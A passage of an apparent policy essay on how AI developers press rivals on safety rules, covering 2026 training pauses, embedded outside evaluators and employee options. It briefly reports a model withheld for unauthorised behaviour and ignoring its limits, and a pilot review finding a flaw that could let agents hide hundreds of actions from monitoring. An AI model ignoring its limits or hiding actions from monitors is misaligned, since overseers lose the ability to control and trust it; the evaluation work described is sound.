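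A company that keeps its stricter rule when the other does not bears the expense of the delay or the extra safeguards. It prevents harm only where it controls the danger, as Microsoft did when it held back Grok 4. The other company has no reason to copy the rule unless it is losing customers or staff to the stricter company, or finds that the rule costs less than it feared.

Withholding access puts more pressure on the other side. Suppose an early trial is worth $2 million to the distributor, and losing the developer's next model would cost it $10 million. A threat to withhold that model should make the distributor wait if it believes the threat, but it may not, because the developer would lose its fees by carrying it out. And if a rival sells an equally good model, the distributor can switch. The Pentagon did roughly this when it turned to other suppliers, so Anthropic kept its rule without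 changing what its customer wanted to do.

Publishing the disagreement damages goodwill, may break a confidentiality clause, and makes it harder for either company to back down. It works if the other company depends on people who will read the account and can act on it, such as customers or a regulator. A company should publish the disputed clause and a list of dates, because readers can judge these more easily than a general accusation.

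A commitment that others can match requires the least sacrifice when the company would want to keep it anyway. Rivals are most likely to match it if they give up little by doing so and outsiders can see who has matched it. The company should leave each rival to decide for itself, because the subscribers who sued four developers in September relied in their lawsuit on public replies by the developers' leaders to such an offer.

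Amodei believes that one company's responsible practices can spread to others through hiring. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. thezvi likes the idea but worries that some recruits may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies. Amodei's only evidence is his own experience. Even if he is right, a rival would probably give up less for a few good recruits than for a large share of the market.

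### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their own work in 2026. The August entries below come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI | Training of its latest models for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August |
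| By the end of August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until at least January, and the general release of new frontier models |

OpenAI stopped mostly because of problems with its own models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns, and said it had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. It gave up the income from a finished product, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026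 while it continued its safety work. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop too, because a model that ignores its limits can also hurt the company that sells it.

Anthropic's delay was more clearly voluntary. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and that the company wanted better protection for its model weights and better alignment before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. He might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying that holding back models had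 led to "costly delays".

Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the best case for doubting this sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when the training starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October, before its stock-market listing. It also kept selling new products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway.

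The disclosure to investors also counts in Anthropic's favour, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. It is less clear how much Anthropic gave up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day. Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier decision. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

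The delay may also gain very little time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a model of AI progress to estimate its effect. His median estimate is that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would have more effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates are very uncertain, and they leave out the benefit Amodei stressed most, that the weights would be harder to steal.

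### Did any rival slow down?

No evidence has emerged that a rival slowed in response to any of these pauses. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's plan. Those releases came after OpenAI's pauses but before Amodei announced the plan, so it is too early to say how Google will respond to it.

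Anthropic's delay came about two months after OpenAI's September pause, but Amodei didn't present it as a response to that pause. He had written in his September essay that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. OpenAI's accident may therefore have influenced Anthropic more than OpenAI's pause did.

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, explains why a careful company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome to 60% by stopping alone.

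The same reasoning makes a delay a closer decision. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. Now suppose a delay raises Anthropic's own figure to 82% but cuts its chance of being first to 45%:

0.45 × 82% + 0.55 × 60% = 69.9%

The delay gains nothing unless rivals become more careful too. If their figure rises from 60% to 62%, the total rises to 71%. So the case for a costly delay can depend on a response from rivals that nobody has observed. The argument also has the weakness that every company can believe it is the most careful.

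Lifland suggests a way for a country to limit this risk. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the US would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, but a company could still take a similar approach by announcing in advance how long it will wait, what it wants from its rivals and what it will do if they refuse. It would have to check the announcement with a competition lawyer first.

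### The commitment that OpenAI matched

Amodei had more success with a less demanding offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to its work, whatever its rivals did. Huamani and Chan report that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was defending each company's freedom to choose when to stop. Two weeks later, Meta signed the White House Accord, which requires an outside auditor or evaluator but contains nothing about a common pace.

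Anthropic carried out part of its promise within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that compared the developers' frameworks. It was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and those for Apollo at OpenAI come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

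| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Two reports |
| Redactions | Limited, for example to customer data and some details of the model's architecture | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

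Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He later criticised both companies for giving less than full employee-like access, and attributed the limits partly to their need to protect trade secrets.

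OpenAI's terms have still improved since the summer. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, whereas the evaluators in an earlier pilot couldn't disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In that pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.

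The pilot began before Amodei made his offer, so OpenAI might have admitted more evaluators anyway. But the offer gave Altman a reason to promise more in public and gave critics a standard to hold him to.

OpenAI could match this commitment without postponing a product, because a developer can keep training and selling models while evaluators work. Evaluators do take up staff time, and companies worry that they might pass secrets to rivals. The offer was also vague enough that a company could claim to have matched it while giving less. Apollo Research warned in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The next company to make an offer like this should therefore state how many evaluators it will admit, for how long, what they may see and what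 they may publish.

Embedded evaluators could also make a pause more convincing. Amodei calls embedding them the key step in verifying promises to slow down. A team with METR's access could probably check whether Anthropic starts its training run in January and whether it keeps to its 14-day wait. If METR published the dates, rivals would no longer have to take Anthropic's word.

### What an employee can do

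Employees often learn about a conflict between safety rules before outsiders do, but they have little power to settle it. Internal dissent is the easiest option and sometimes works. KTVU's account of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that researchers' objections helped stop a major release. They objected while someone with authority could still decide. If the dispute is with another company, though, an employee's superiors can change only their own company's conduct. The employee should put the objection in writing and name the rule, so that nobody can later claim the company didn't know.

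An employee can also report a danger to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks from retaliation if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report such concerns internally. The law helps if a company has broken its own framework, but much less if a partner has a laxer rule. An employee should get legal advice before sharing confidential documents.

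Resigning publicly can attract attention that an internal memo can't, but an employee can do it only once and loses access to the company's information. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a dire warning about AI, and within days the leaders of several laboratories had called for slower development. Huamani and Chan report this sequence, but it doesn't prove that the resignation prompted those calls. In his essay that month, Amodei gave two other reasons, the faster pace of AI progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. A resignation also removes a cautious person from the company, which may weaken the next internal objection.

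Employees of several laboratories took a less demanding route with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes their argument that society may need the option to buy time to address new risks and strengthen oversight. They say that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They therefore want those tools to exist and don't ask their own employers to stop first.

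That makes the letter easier to sign and easier for an executive to support. Amodei linked to it in his September essay and used its title for his plan. The signatories can't make two companies adopt the same rule, but they can show each company's leaders that staff at its rivals have the same worry. A leader who knows this has a little less reason to fear slowing down alone.
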